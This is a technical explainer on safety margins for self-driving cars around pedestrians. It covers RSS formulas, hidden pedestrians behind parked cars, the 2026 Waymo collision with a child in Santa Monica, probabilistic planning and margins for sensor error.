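Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the road users are too close both lengthways and sideways. Cars can drive side by side in neighbouring lanes as long as the sideways gap between them is safe, and a car can follow another in the same lane as long as it stays a safe distance behind.

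When the lengthways and sideways distances are both too short, each party must make a "proper response", which depends on which distance became too short last. If it was the lengthways distance, the rear car may accelerate by no more than *a* during its response time. It must then brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and a stopped car must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. If it was the sideways distance, both parties must stop drifting towards each other.

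When the other party fails to respond properly, the car must also take evasive action if it can find a manoeuvre that avoids the collision without breaking its obligations to anyone else. To plan the manoeuvre, the car may assume that the other party will keep doing what it is doing now.

### Pedestrians, right of way and roads without lanes

For pedestrians, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues change the parameters and add routes and priorities. On a typical residential street the pedestrian has priority, so cars must yield. On a fast road with a pavement, cars have priority and need not allow for someone on the pavement running into the road. At a crossing with signals, priority changes with the lights.

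When two parties are on crossing routes, the distance between them is safe if the one without priority can still stop before reaching the other's route. If it can't, the distance can still be safe if the party further from the crossing point could stop behind the nearer one, or if the two would reach that point at different times. A car with a green light must therefore brake for a pedestrian who walks out against a red light if it still has room to stop. If the car is too close to stop when she walks out, it is not responsible for hitting her.

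Car parks and many residential streets have no lanes to define "lengthways" and "sideways", so RSS compares the sets of paths that each party could follow while braking or while driving on. It limits how quickly a car can change the curve it is following, since a car with its steering wheel held still moves roughly in a circle. For a pedestrian, it limits how much she can change heading during the response time and assumes that she then continues in a straight line. If she is standing still, she could set off in any direction. Gamerdinger and colleagues stress that pedestrians can turn abruptly, so the straight line is a less reliable assumption for a pedestrian than the circle is for a car.

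Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give two examples on a residential street. Both use a response time of 0.5 s and assume that the pedestrian accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². The first pedestrian is standing. In half a second she can move 0.25 m and reach 1 m/s, and she needs another 0.25 m to stop. The car must therefore be able to accelerate for its response time, then brake, and still stay outside a circle with a radius of 50 cm around her. This assumes that she stops. If she decides to cross the street, she leaves the circle in less than a second.

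The second pedestrian is running at 10 km/h, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say she needs roughly 15 m to stop. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a guide that applies RSS to common types of crash, gives the same figure. However, the stated parameters give only about 5 m: 1.4 m at her initial speed, 0.25 m from accelerating and 3.6 m while slowing to a stop. The difference matters because she is expected to stop for a car that enters her route further away than this distance, and she is at fault if she runs into it. She has more than five seconds to react at 15 m, but less than two at 5 m.

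### What the proof shows

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always gives the proper response will not hit the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. The proof works from one safe moment to the next. The car sets off at a safe distance. If that distance later shrinks to the point where it is no longer safe, it is still just long enough at that moment to avoid a collision in the worst case the formula covers. The car responds, and either the distance becomes safe again or the car stops without a collision. The same argument applies from there.

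The formula lets the car check now whether it can avoid a collision later. Hasuo describes this as the central idea of RSS, in which the proper response leads to no collision whenever the distance condition holds. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains why proving this is feasible. It treats each vehicle as a black box bound by a contract, so the proof does not depend on how the driving software works.

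The car also runs the check separately for each nearby road user, which keeps the calculation manageable on a busy street. For each one, it calculates the most it may accelerate, then obeys the strictest of these limits.

If everyone kept to the rules, nobody would collide, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia" and don't expect it to happen. A car boxed in by traffic on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and the only way to rule out such situations would be not to drive. They claim that a car that follows RSS will not cause a collision, provided that its assumptions about others hold.

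The proof also assumes that the car has detected the road users around it. According to *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), RSS cannot guarantee a safe distance to a vehicle that the perception software has missed. The same is true of a missed pedestrian.

### Checking the proof by machine

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the lengthways rules with KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about software that controls moving objects. They confirmed that two cars following the rules do not collide, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that, under the formula's assumptions, any initial gap shorter than the formula requires leads to a collision in the worst case.

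They left the sideways rules to future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can switch from drifting left to drifting right without stopping, so the lengthways proof does not carry over easily. Their proof therefore does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb and approaches the car from the side. Proofs for junctions also came later than proofs for straight roads. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents what it calls the first formal framework for such proofs at junctions, six years after Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published the model.

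In a joint project with Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, Koopman and colleagues found a flaw in the lengthways formula. The formula compares the positions where the two cars stop, so it can give a minimum gap too small to prevent a collision while both are still braking. Suppose both cars are driving at 50 km/h. The front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car continues at constant speed for 0.5 s before braking at 8 m/s². The rear car stops in a shorter distance, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. However, during the rear car's response time, the front car slows by 2 m/s and the gap shrinks by 0.5 m. The gap shrinks by another 0.5 m before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed. The cars therefore collide if the initial gap is less than 1 m.

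The original proof is correct under its assumption that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to. Hasuo calls this assumption crucial, and Strauss and Mitsch build it into their model. A developer would violate it by entering the real braking figures for a car with good brakes behind a heavily loaded van, and nothing in the formula would show the mistake. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case. The term makes no difference for a stationary pedestrian, because the gap is then smallest when the car has stopped.

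*Vision Zero* (2019) also generalises the formula to allow any pattern of speed over time instead of constant braking. This lets a developer account for brakes that build up force gradually, whereas the original formula assumes full braking from the first instant.

### How much the answer depends on the parameters

The table shows the minimum distance at 50 km/h when one value changes at a time. The illustrative starting values are a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² by the car and 8 m/s² by the car in front.

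| Change | Distance to a standing pedestrian | Distance to a car ahead at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m | 13.6 m |
| Response time of 1.0 s | 35.9 m | 23.9 m |
| Own braking of 4 m/s² | 34.9 m | 22.8 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 23.0 m | 11.0 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 25.7 m | 16.0 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 25.7 m | 25.7 m |

For the standing pedestrian, the distance depends only on the car's own values, which the developer can measure. Half a second of extra delay adds about 10 m, slightly more than braking at 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² does. If the pedestrian is moving, the distance also depends on how she moves, and nobody can measure that in advance. With the acceleration and braking from the residential street example, she adds 2.6 m if she walks at 1.5 m/s and 8.5 m if she runs at 4 m/s.

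A developer cannot avoid the problem by assuming the hardest possible braking. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a car that had to guarantee it would never hit the vehicle ahead would have to treat every vehicle as if it had a racing car's brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A higher b_max makes the assumption fail less often but forces the car to follow at a greater distance. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what human and robotic drivers may expect of each other.

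IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, addresses this choice. Hasuo highlights the work towards it among efforts to bring RSS into standards. The standard sets out the kinds of assumption a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake, and requires them to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. It does not prescribe the numbers, so two developers can follow it and assume different top speeds for a pedestrian. Gamerdinger and colleagues argue for erring on the high side, which is one reason they use 2.8 m/s. A developer who picks 1.5 m/s for a street should be able to explain why a running child is not reasonably foreseeable there.

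### Blame and harm

An objection to RSS is that it defines who is to blame for a collision, not how much harm the collision does. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light 10 m in front of a car, then with the base values a car at 30 km/h stops just short of her, and a car at 50 km/h hits her at 45 km/h. She stepped out inside the RSS distance in both cases, so neither car would be responsible for a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude from a similar example that the car can drive at normal speed without allowing for the pedestrian at the kerb.

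Read literally, the RSS duty to take evasive action applies only if some manoeuvre would avoid the collision altogether. If none would, the definitions do not require a car with priority to brake so that it hits the pedestrian at a lower speed. RSS does not forbid this braking, and any sensible developer would add it, but a car could comply with RSS without it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue convincingly that no car in traffic can guarantee it will never hit anybody, and that a car that tried would drive so defensively that it confused other drivers and blocked the road. They also intend that a car with a duty to take evasive action should compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes, not just follow the rules.

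Mobileye answers a narrower objection, about two cars on crossing routes. RSS may assign all the blame to the car with priority because it could have braked, even though most people would also blame the driver who pulled out. Mobileye replies that RSS is deliberately strict with the self-driving car and will never clear it of blame where human judgement would find it at fault. This is a reasonable answer about fairness between drivers, but a developer cannot use it to decide how fast to pass a pedestrian who has no priority and may make a mistake.

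Assigning blame clearly also helps manufacturers commercially. Hasuo notes that uncertainty about liability is a heavy burden for them, and that under RSS a vehicle that respects the principles is not responsible for an accident. However, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from the proper response in a way that benefits other road users. An example might be a car that brakes earlier than it has to for a pedestrian without priority.

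The RSS distance is still useful despite this objection, but it should not be the only limit. A developer can require that distance for everyone in the car's path and separately cap the speed at which the car could hit someone who steps into the path, as in the previous section.

### The last distance at which a bus can still avoid someone

*ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. They allow for a car that accelerates first and then brakes less hard than it could. A developer may also want to know the shortest distance at which at least one manoeuvre would still avoid the collision.

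*Evaluating Safety Envelopes for Bus-VRU Interactions* (Elawad, Murgovski and Kovaceva, 2026) calculates this limit for a bus approaching a vulnerable road user (VRU), meaning a pedestrian or cyclist, in its path. The software searches for the combination of braking and steering that can start latest. The bus may stop before reaching the person or steer past and stop afterwards, but it must stay in its lane. The manoeuvre must also stay within limits on how dangerous it feels to the person outside and how uncomfortable it is for standing passengers.

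If the manoeuvre may make up to 75% of standing passengers uncomfortable, a bus travelling at 50 km/h needs 53.7 m to stop or 21.9 m to steer past with a sideways offset of 2.3 m. The steering distance falls to 17.5 m if the manoeuvre may make all of them uncomfortable. In one comparison with real crashes, steering needed less distance than stopping at speeds above 40 km/h. This makes sense because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while steering distance grows roughly in proportion to speed, since moving a vehicle sideways takes a similar time at any speed.

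The bus's stopping distance is more than twice the 23 m in the table for a car, and much of the difference is due to passenger comfort. The figure corresponds to braking at only about 2 m/s². Braking harder would protect the pedestrian but could throw standing passengers to the floor, so setting the margin for a bus involves a trade-off between pedestrian and passenger safety. Steering past is also risky, because the calculation treats the pedestrian as a fixed rectangle, and someone who sees a bus coming may well jump the same way it swerves.

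Elawad and colleagues compared their limits with 43 crashes in which a bus hit a crossing pedestrian. They report that in all but one, the driver began braking too late for any permitted manoeuvre to prevent the crash. In the remaining crash, the driver was travelling at 28 km/h and began braking 17.1 m away. The bus could have stopped within 13.8 m, but the driver braked at only 3.5 m/s².

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because in 27 of the 43 crashes the records show no braking before the impact, so the distance was zero and had to fall inside any limit. The distances may also be measured from different points on the vehicle. Elawad and colleagues locate the bus by the middle of its rear axle, so their distances appear to include most of the bus's length. Stopping from 28 km/h at their maximum braking of 9 m/s² would take about 5 m, including the time the brakes need to build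 up, rather than 13.8 m. If the crash records measure from the front bumper, some of the other drivers could have avoided the collision too.

### An idealised vehicle that still hits someone

*Potential Reduction in Pedestrian Collisions with an Autonomous Vehicle*, a 2017 NHTSA conference paper by Detwiller and Gabler, examines whether a car that obeyed every rule and drove cautiously would avoid every pedestrian. They used records of 523 crashes from six American cities between 1994 and 1998, and in each case replaced the driver with a hypothetical self-driving car that had perfect sensors in all weather.

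Obeying traffic rules, such as yielding at crossings and keeping to the speed limit, would have avoided 209 of the crashes (40%). Detwiller and Gabler then added rules for driving cautiously near hazards such as children, parked cars and people walking towards the road. These rules would have avoided another 287 (55%), which left 27 conflicts.

In 24 of the 27 cases, the pedestrian was visible for at least a second, which Detwiller and Gabler considered long enough for emergency braking to avoid or soften the impact. They could not evaluate two others. In the last case, a woman ran out through the plants on a central reservation, and the car would have had an estimated 0.375 s to react. With the illustrative response time of 0.5 s, the brakes would not have taken effect before the impact. None of the cautious-driving rules applied. In the real crash, the car hit her at about 31 km/h and broke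 bones in her leg.

The estimate of one collision in 523 is probably too optimistic, because the rules for cautious driving do not specify a speed, and Detwiller and Gabler assumed that caution would prevent the crash wherever one of these rules applied. With the base values, a car that has one second of warning can stop in time only if it is going no faster than 22 km/h. The warning times are estimates based on the number of lanes the pedestrian had crossed and an assumed speed of 2 m/s for walking or 4 m/s for running. In 19% of the 314 crashes in which the driver had broken no traffic rule, the driver had a second or less to react. If every pedestrian had been running, the share would have been about 40%.

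Detwiller and Gabler conclude that self-driving cars will still need soft front ends or external airbags. They could not assess whether something had hidden the pedestrian from view, and they expect that accounting for this would reduce the number of crashes the car could avoid.

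## Allowing for pedestrians the sensors cannot see

Detwiller and Gabler gave their hypothetical car perfect sensors, but even perfect sensors cannot see someone standing behind a parked van. That person is not on the planner's list of pedestrians, so the planner cannot apply the 1 m rule or the RSS distances to them.

These limits apply only once the pedestrian comes into view, when the car may already be unable to meet them. If she steps out from behind the van 8 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, and with the base values the car hits her at 48 km/h. Staying a metre away from the van helps little, since she can walk that metre in 0.67 s. A person in plain view whom the software misreads is a different problem, because the software has at least detected her.

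### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left into 24th Street and hit a 9-year-old girl. The most detailed official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator.

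In daylight, on a dry road, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, moved towards its front and crossed the road "at a rapid pace", between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead, a large SUV. The Waymo car was approaching from the other end of the queue at 17 mph (27 km/h), so the Suburban was between the car and the girl. The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight, when she had almost crossed its path from the left. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

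The school-zone speed limit at that spot was 25 mph (40 km/h). A 15 mph (24 km/h) zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

Waymo presents the collision as a success for its software. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the company claims that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, then braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's claim that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the approach speed and the braking but gives no impact speed.

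Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians about (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency reported other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It also described the SUV as double-parked, whereas NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign. Either way, children were likely to be getting out of stationary vehicles there.

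Waymo's 14 mph figure doesn't resolve NHTSA's question. If "the same situation" includes the approach speed, the human driver in the model is also doing 17 mph when the girl appears, so the model compares only how quickly the human and the software brake. A careful driver might already have slowed down for the queue.

Waymo's figures suggest that the car would have stopped in time if it had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. As the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, the square fell from 289 to 36, a drop of 253, which is more than the 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. This holds for any response time and braking rate, because a slower car also covers less ground before its brakes take hold. But the calculation relies on Waymo's figures and assumes that the girl would have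 come out at the same distance ahead of the car.

Neither investigation appears to have reached a conclusion. NTSB's account, released on 3 March 2026, leaves the probable cause open. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision without reporting an outcome. The same month, *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), on the Albanian news site Albeu, described that investigation as still under way. NHTSA had asked how the cars identify school zones, how Waymo determines the speed limit in them, and how the cars detect children and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

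### Assuming that someone is there

Developers can protect people the sensors cannot see by adding an imaginary person to the software's list of pedestrians. The software first has to work out where its blind areas are. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines these as the parts of the map that are neither visible to the sensors nor filled by an object. Software can find them by tracing straight lines outwards from the lidar until they meet something solid.

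The software then assumes that a pedestrian is standing at the edge of each blind area, at the point nearest the car's path. Researchers often call an imaginary road user like this a phantom. The car must be able to stop before the place where the pedestrian could step out, so its speed depends on the length of clear road before that place. The table uses the stopping-distance formula with the base values and with the illustrative 4 m/s² for a wet road.

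| Clear view | Highest speed, dry | Highest speed, dry, stopping 1 m short | Highest speed, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 16 km/h | 17 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 28 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 15 m | 39 km/h | 37 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 45 km/h | 39 km/h |

"Clear view" here means the distance to the nearest point where a hidden person could enter the car's path. It is often much shorter than the distance visible to the cameras along the road. On a straight street, the cameras may show 200 m of empty tarmac while the nearest gap between parked cars is 5 m ahead.

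The limit doesn't last long at a single obstruction, such as a van parked before a crossing, because the car sees further behind the van as it approaches, and the software can remove the phantom once the whole area is in view. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safety Assessment for Precautionary Collision Avoidance*, Teng and Lyu (2024) calculate the area that a hidden pedestrian could reach half a second and one second later, and plan around it. In one of their test runs, the car slows gently and steers away from the blind spot, then accelerates once the blind spot is gone.

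A developer also has to decide how the phantom behaves. It is safer to assume that she will keep walking than that she will look before stepping out, because whatever hides her usually blocks her view of the car too. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, had 54 people cross a two-lane road in virtual reality. Driverless trucks in the near lane made people cross more cautiously, though less so in rain. The trucks also hid vehicles in the far lane, which raised the risk there. In Santa Monica, the Suburban may similarly have hidden the Waymo car from the girl.

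Whether a sensor can see a pedestrian also depends on the pedestrian's height. A roof-mounted sensor may see an adult's head above a low parked car but miss a child standing in the same place. If the software works from a flat map and marks that spot as visible, it won't put a phantom pedestrian there, and the car can hit the child even while keeping to its speed limit.

### A street lined with parked cars

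Parked cars create a new blind area every few metres. As a self-driving car approaches a gap between two of them, its clear view shrinks towards zero, and so does the speed that the table allows. The sensors do not see into the gap soon enough to help. Suppose the car passes 1 m from the parked row, with its lidar in the middle of the roof, about 2 m from the row. When the lidar is 10 m short of the gap, it can see a person standing half a metre past the nearer parked car's bumper only if she is within 10 cm of the open road. At 3 m, it can see her if she is within about 33 cm.

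If the software assumed that she could be in the path at any moment, the car would have to stop at every gap. It can do better by allowing for the time she needs to walk from the parked row to the path. If c is the sideways distance from the row to the side of the car, w her speed, b the braking and t the response time, the car can stop before she enters its path at speeds up to

v = b × (c/w − t)

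This is the earlier formula for impact speed, with that speed set to zero. The table applies it to an adult walking at 1.5 m/s and a child running at 3 m/s.

| Distance from the parked row | Highest speed for a walking adult | Time to drive 200 m at that speed | Highest speed for a running child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 km/h | 200 s | none |
| 1.5 m | 11 km/h | 67 s | none |
| 2 m | 18 km/h | 40 s | 4 km/h |
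| 3 m | 32 km/h | 22 s | 11 km/h |

A car travelling at 30 km/h covers the same 200 m in 24 s. A car that passes 1 m from the parked row and plans for a walking adult takes more than eight times as long, and one that plans for a running child cannot use the street at all. Wang and colleagues say more generally that a car that had to be certain of avoiding everyone might be unable to move until it had seen the whole hidden area. Drivers stuck behind a car doing 4 km/h would also try to overtake it, which creates new dangers for anyone crossing.

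The easiest improvement is to drive farther from the row of parked cars. If the hidden pedestrian is a walking adult, each extra half metre of clearance raises the permitted speed by about 7 km/h. On a narrow two-way street, however, moving over soon puts the car in the path of oncoming traffic. Roadside sensors or messages from other vehicles could fill in some blind areas, but according to Wang and colleagues they cannot cover every driving environment.

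Another option is to limit the severity of a collision. The 24 km/h impact limit for adults lets the car pass 1 m from the row at about 28 km/h, which is fast enough to make the street usable. But the Waymo car was travelling at 27 km/h when a nine-year-old came out. The limit is based on an injury curve for adults, so a developer can't use it to justify that speed outside a school.

### Worst case or probability

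Most gaps between parked cars have no pedestrian in them, but a worst-case rule treats every gap as if one were there. Wang and colleagues instead let the developer choose a tolerance ε and require the probability of passing without a collision, Ψ, to be at least 1 − ε.

They estimate Ψ by simulating the approach many times from each combination of position and speed. In each run, pedestrians come out from behind a truck at random times, and the car cruises until it sees one and then brakes. Ψ is the share of runs without a collision. The car can then look up Ψ in a table while driving. If Ψ is above 1 − ε, the car drives normally. If not, it chooses the acceleration u closest to normal that satisfies

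(dΨ/dv) × u + (dΨ/dp) × v ≥ −α × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

where p is its position, v its speed and α a constant, set to 0.2 in the experiments. The left-hand side is the rate at which Ψ is changing. When Ψ is below the target, the right-hand side is positive, so Ψ has to rise. Far from the crossing, this makes the car slow down. Beyond a certain point it is more likely to avoid a collision by getting past quickly, so it accelerates. Ψ only counts whether a collision happens, which means that hitting someone at 50 km/h is no worse than hitting her at 10 km/h. A developer who used this method would need a separate cap on speed.

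Wang and colleagues compared the method with five others in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their pedestrians crossed at 1 m/s. For three starting points, the table gives the share of 50 trials without a collision, followed by the travel time.

| Method | 180 m away, at 7 km/h | 120 m away, at 22 km/h | 60 m away, at 7 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
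| Brake whenever the estimated risk is above zero | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Plan for a phantom pedestrian | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| Always stop at the crossing | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Learned driving model (TransFuser) | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
| Hold a set speed and ignore the blind area | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

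The probabilistic method was about as safe as braking at any sign of risk, and from two of the three starting points it took half the time. The time saving is probably real, but the safety figures are too coarse to show which of the better methods is safest. A 98% safety rate means one collision in 50 trials, and even a method with no collisions could have a true collision rate of about 6%. The targets were also lenient, allowing a collision in 5% or 10% of crossings, far more than would be acceptable on a real street.

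In theory, a car using the phantom method should never hit a pedestrian who walks no faster than the method assumes, but it did in up to 18% of trials. Wang and colleagues attribute the collisions to an inaccurate model of how the car moves. A worst-case rule can therefore fail even when its assumption about the pedestrian is correct, if the car doesn't brake as the planner expects.

The comparison also favoured the probabilistic method because Wang and colleagues calculated Ψ with the same pattern of arrivals they then used in the tests, averaging several seconds between pedestrians. A real car would have to estimate how often people step out, and that estimate greatly affects how much the car slows down. Suppose a developer tolerates one collision per million gaps. If someone steps out of one gap in a million, the car meets the target even if it hits every one of them, so the rule doesn't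 slow it at all. But if someone steps out of one gap in a thousand, the car has to avoid 999 of every thousand people who do.

NHTSA's question about caution can be read in these terms. A planner that used a citywide average for how often unseen pedestrians step into the road would drive much too fast past the queue outside a school at 8:30 in the morning. Visible children, a crossing guard and vehicles stopping to let people out are evidence that the local rate is higher. If the software cannot estimate that rate with any confidence, the developer is better off returning to worst-case assumptions near schools and accepting the delay, which affects only a few streets for short periods of the day.

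### Planners that learn to slow down

Learned planners could pick up such cues from examples, but recorded driving contains few cases in which someone suddenly emerges. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) created such cases for *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They rebuilt 140 recorded street scenes in a simulator and added a vehicle with a pedestrian behind it, who came into view between 1.1 and 2 s before a collision. They also made a matching version of each scene without the pedestrian, to catch planners that brake for no reason.

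The planner learned by imitating a rule-based driver, which slowed before the inserted vehicle in both versions of the scene and stopped only if someone came out. After each round of training, Luo and colleagues identified where the planner still failed and produced more scenes of that kind. They tested two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a navigation instruction into a trajectory, and LAW, a planner of a different design. The table gives their scores before and after five rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

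| Planner | No collision | Slows before the blind spot | Brakes harder once she appears | Brakes needlessly when nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.10 → 0.58 | 0.09 → 0.12 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| LAW | 0.97 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.04 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.01 |

LAW had by far the best collision score before training, because it hardly moved. It braked needlessly in every scene without a pedestrian and made only 11% of the expected progress. ReCogDrive also avoided collisions by moving less when Luo and colleagues left out the scenes without pedestrians. Its collision score rose to 0.94, but its progress when no pedestrian was present fell from 67% to 22%. A developer who judged these planners only by collisions would choose ones that make too little progress to be useful as transport.

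These scores come from single plans, which the planner makes from images recorded on a drive it did not control. When Luo and colleagues let the planners control the simulated car, AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 36% of runs before training and 75% afterwards. Two more rounds of training, with the planner in control, reduced this to 12%. ReCogDrive's collision rate fell from 44% to 10% and then to 5%.

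The ranking changed again on a test track, where ReCogDrive controlled the speed of a full-size vehicle and a dummy came out from behind an obstacle. The original version got past safely in one of five trials, the version trained on single plans in four, and the version with the extra training, which had done best in simulation, in two. With only five trials per version, the differences could be due to chance, but the results don't support choosing a planner by its simulator score.

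The improvement on the track came mostly from slowing early. When the dummy appeared, the better version was typically travelling at 10 km/h and was 3.6 s from the point of conflict, compared with 14 km/h and 1.9 s for the original. The original was still about 7.6 m away, and with the base values a car can stop from 14 km/h in 3.3 m, yet the safety driver had to brake in four of the five trials. None of the versions brought the vehicle to a complete stop. An ordinary emergency brake would probably have prevented most of these failures, so a developer who trains a planner to slow down for blind spots still needs a separate system that brakes when someone comes out of one.

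## Allowing for errors in detection and measurement

The planner checks the 1 m rule against a pedestrian's estimated position, so the true clearance may be smaller, even when she is in plain view. A developer can allow for ordinary measurement errors by adding distance, but this doesn't protect someone the software has missed, mistaken for something else or lost track of.

### The measured metre and the true one

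Suppose a car must stay at least 1 m from pedestrians and plans to pass one with a measured clearance of exactly 1 m. Suppose also that the measurement error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, so about two-thirds of readings are within 0.3 m of the true distance. Readings are too high as often as they are too low, so the true clearance is below 1 m half the time, even though the recorded clearance meets the rule.

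On a bell curve, one error in a thousand lies more than 3.09 standard deviations out on the dangerous side. To keep the true clearance above 1 m in 99.9% of cases, the car needs a measured clearance of 1 + 3.09 × 0.3 = 1.93 m. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) gives the general formula for a robot avoiding pedestrians:

extra distance = √2 × erf⁻¹(1 − 2ε) × s

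Here ε is the share of violations the developer will tolerate, s is the standard deviation of the error along the line between the robot and the pedestrian, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, which software can look up in a table. The table below applies the formula to the 1 m rule.

| Share of cases allowed below 1 m | Measured clearance needed, s = 0.1 m | s = 0.3 m | s = 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
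| 10% | 1.13 m | 1.38 m | 1.77 m |
| 1% | 1.23 m | 1.70 m | 2.40 m |
| 0.1% | 1.31 m | 1.93 m | 2.85 m |
| 0.01% | 1.37 m | 2.12 m | 3.23 m |

Improving the sensors saves more room than relaxing the target. Cutting the standard deviation from 0.3 m to 0.1 m reduces the margin by 62 cm at the 0.1% level, while raising the tolerated share from 0.1% to 10% reduces it by 55 cm. The room matters because a 1.9 m wide car with pedestrians on both sides needs a gap of 3.9 m under the plain 1 m rule and 5.8 m under the rule enlarged to allow for measurement error.

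Adding all 93 cm is justified if the original metre is meant to leave room for the pedestrian to step sideways, because the full metre must be available when she does. If the developer chose 1 m partly to absorb measurement errors, adding 93 cm allows for the same errors twice. At a measured clearance of 1 m, the true clearance is below 1 m half the time, but the car would touch the pedestrian in only about one case in 2,300.

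The even split between high and low readings also requires the planner's choice of path to be independent of the error, which it often isn't. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the middle of a wide road, with the same true clearance on either side. If the software places her 0.3 m too far to the left, the gap on the right looks 0.3 m wider than it is, and a planner that chooses the wider gap will pass on the right. With such a planner, the reading on the chosen side is never too low, and with the errors assumed here it is too high by 0.24 m on average.

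### Limiting the probability of a violation

The 1.93 m limit is a simple case of a probabilistic constraint, or chance constraint, which limits how likely a plan is to break a rule. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) uses this general form for avoiding other vehicles:

P(C(x, w) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

where x is the state of the car, w is whatever the software doesn't know exactly, and C is zero or less when the car keeps to the rule. For the 1 m rule, C is 1 m minus the true clearance.

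A margin written this way can change with the uncertainty. The planner in *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) recalculates the uncertainty in real time and accounts for its direction, instead of enlarging every obstacle by a fixed amount. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 m lengthways and 0.3 m sideways, the 99.9% target requires 1.31 m in front of the bumper and 1.93 m at the side. When the uncertainty grows, the robot reacts earlier and leaves more room, but it takes longer paths and steers and brakes more.

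When the estimated uncertainty falls, the margin shrinks, which is dangerous if the estimate is too low. If the software estimates a standard deviation of 0.1 m when the true value is 0.3 m, it will accept a measured clearance of 1.31 m, and the true clearance will be below 1 m in 15% of cases instead of 0.1%.

The shape of the error distribution also matters. Suppose 99 readings in 100 have errors with the usual standard deviation of 0.3 m, but one in 100 comes from a bad reflection or a confusion between two people and has an error with a standard deviation of 2 m. At a measured clearance of 1.93 m, the chance of a violation rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. In about two-fifths of those violations there is no clearance left, which a probabilistic constraint doesn't take into account because it limits only how often violations occur.

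A developer who relied only on the standard deviation of the errors, and assumed nothing about the shape of their distribution, would need a measured clearance of about 10.5 m to reach 99.9%. *U-OBCA* (2026) assumes more than this, but doesn't depend on one exact distribution. Its "distributionally robust" constraints must hold for every error distribution within a chosen distance of the estimated one. The developer still has to decide how far the true distribution might be from the estimate.

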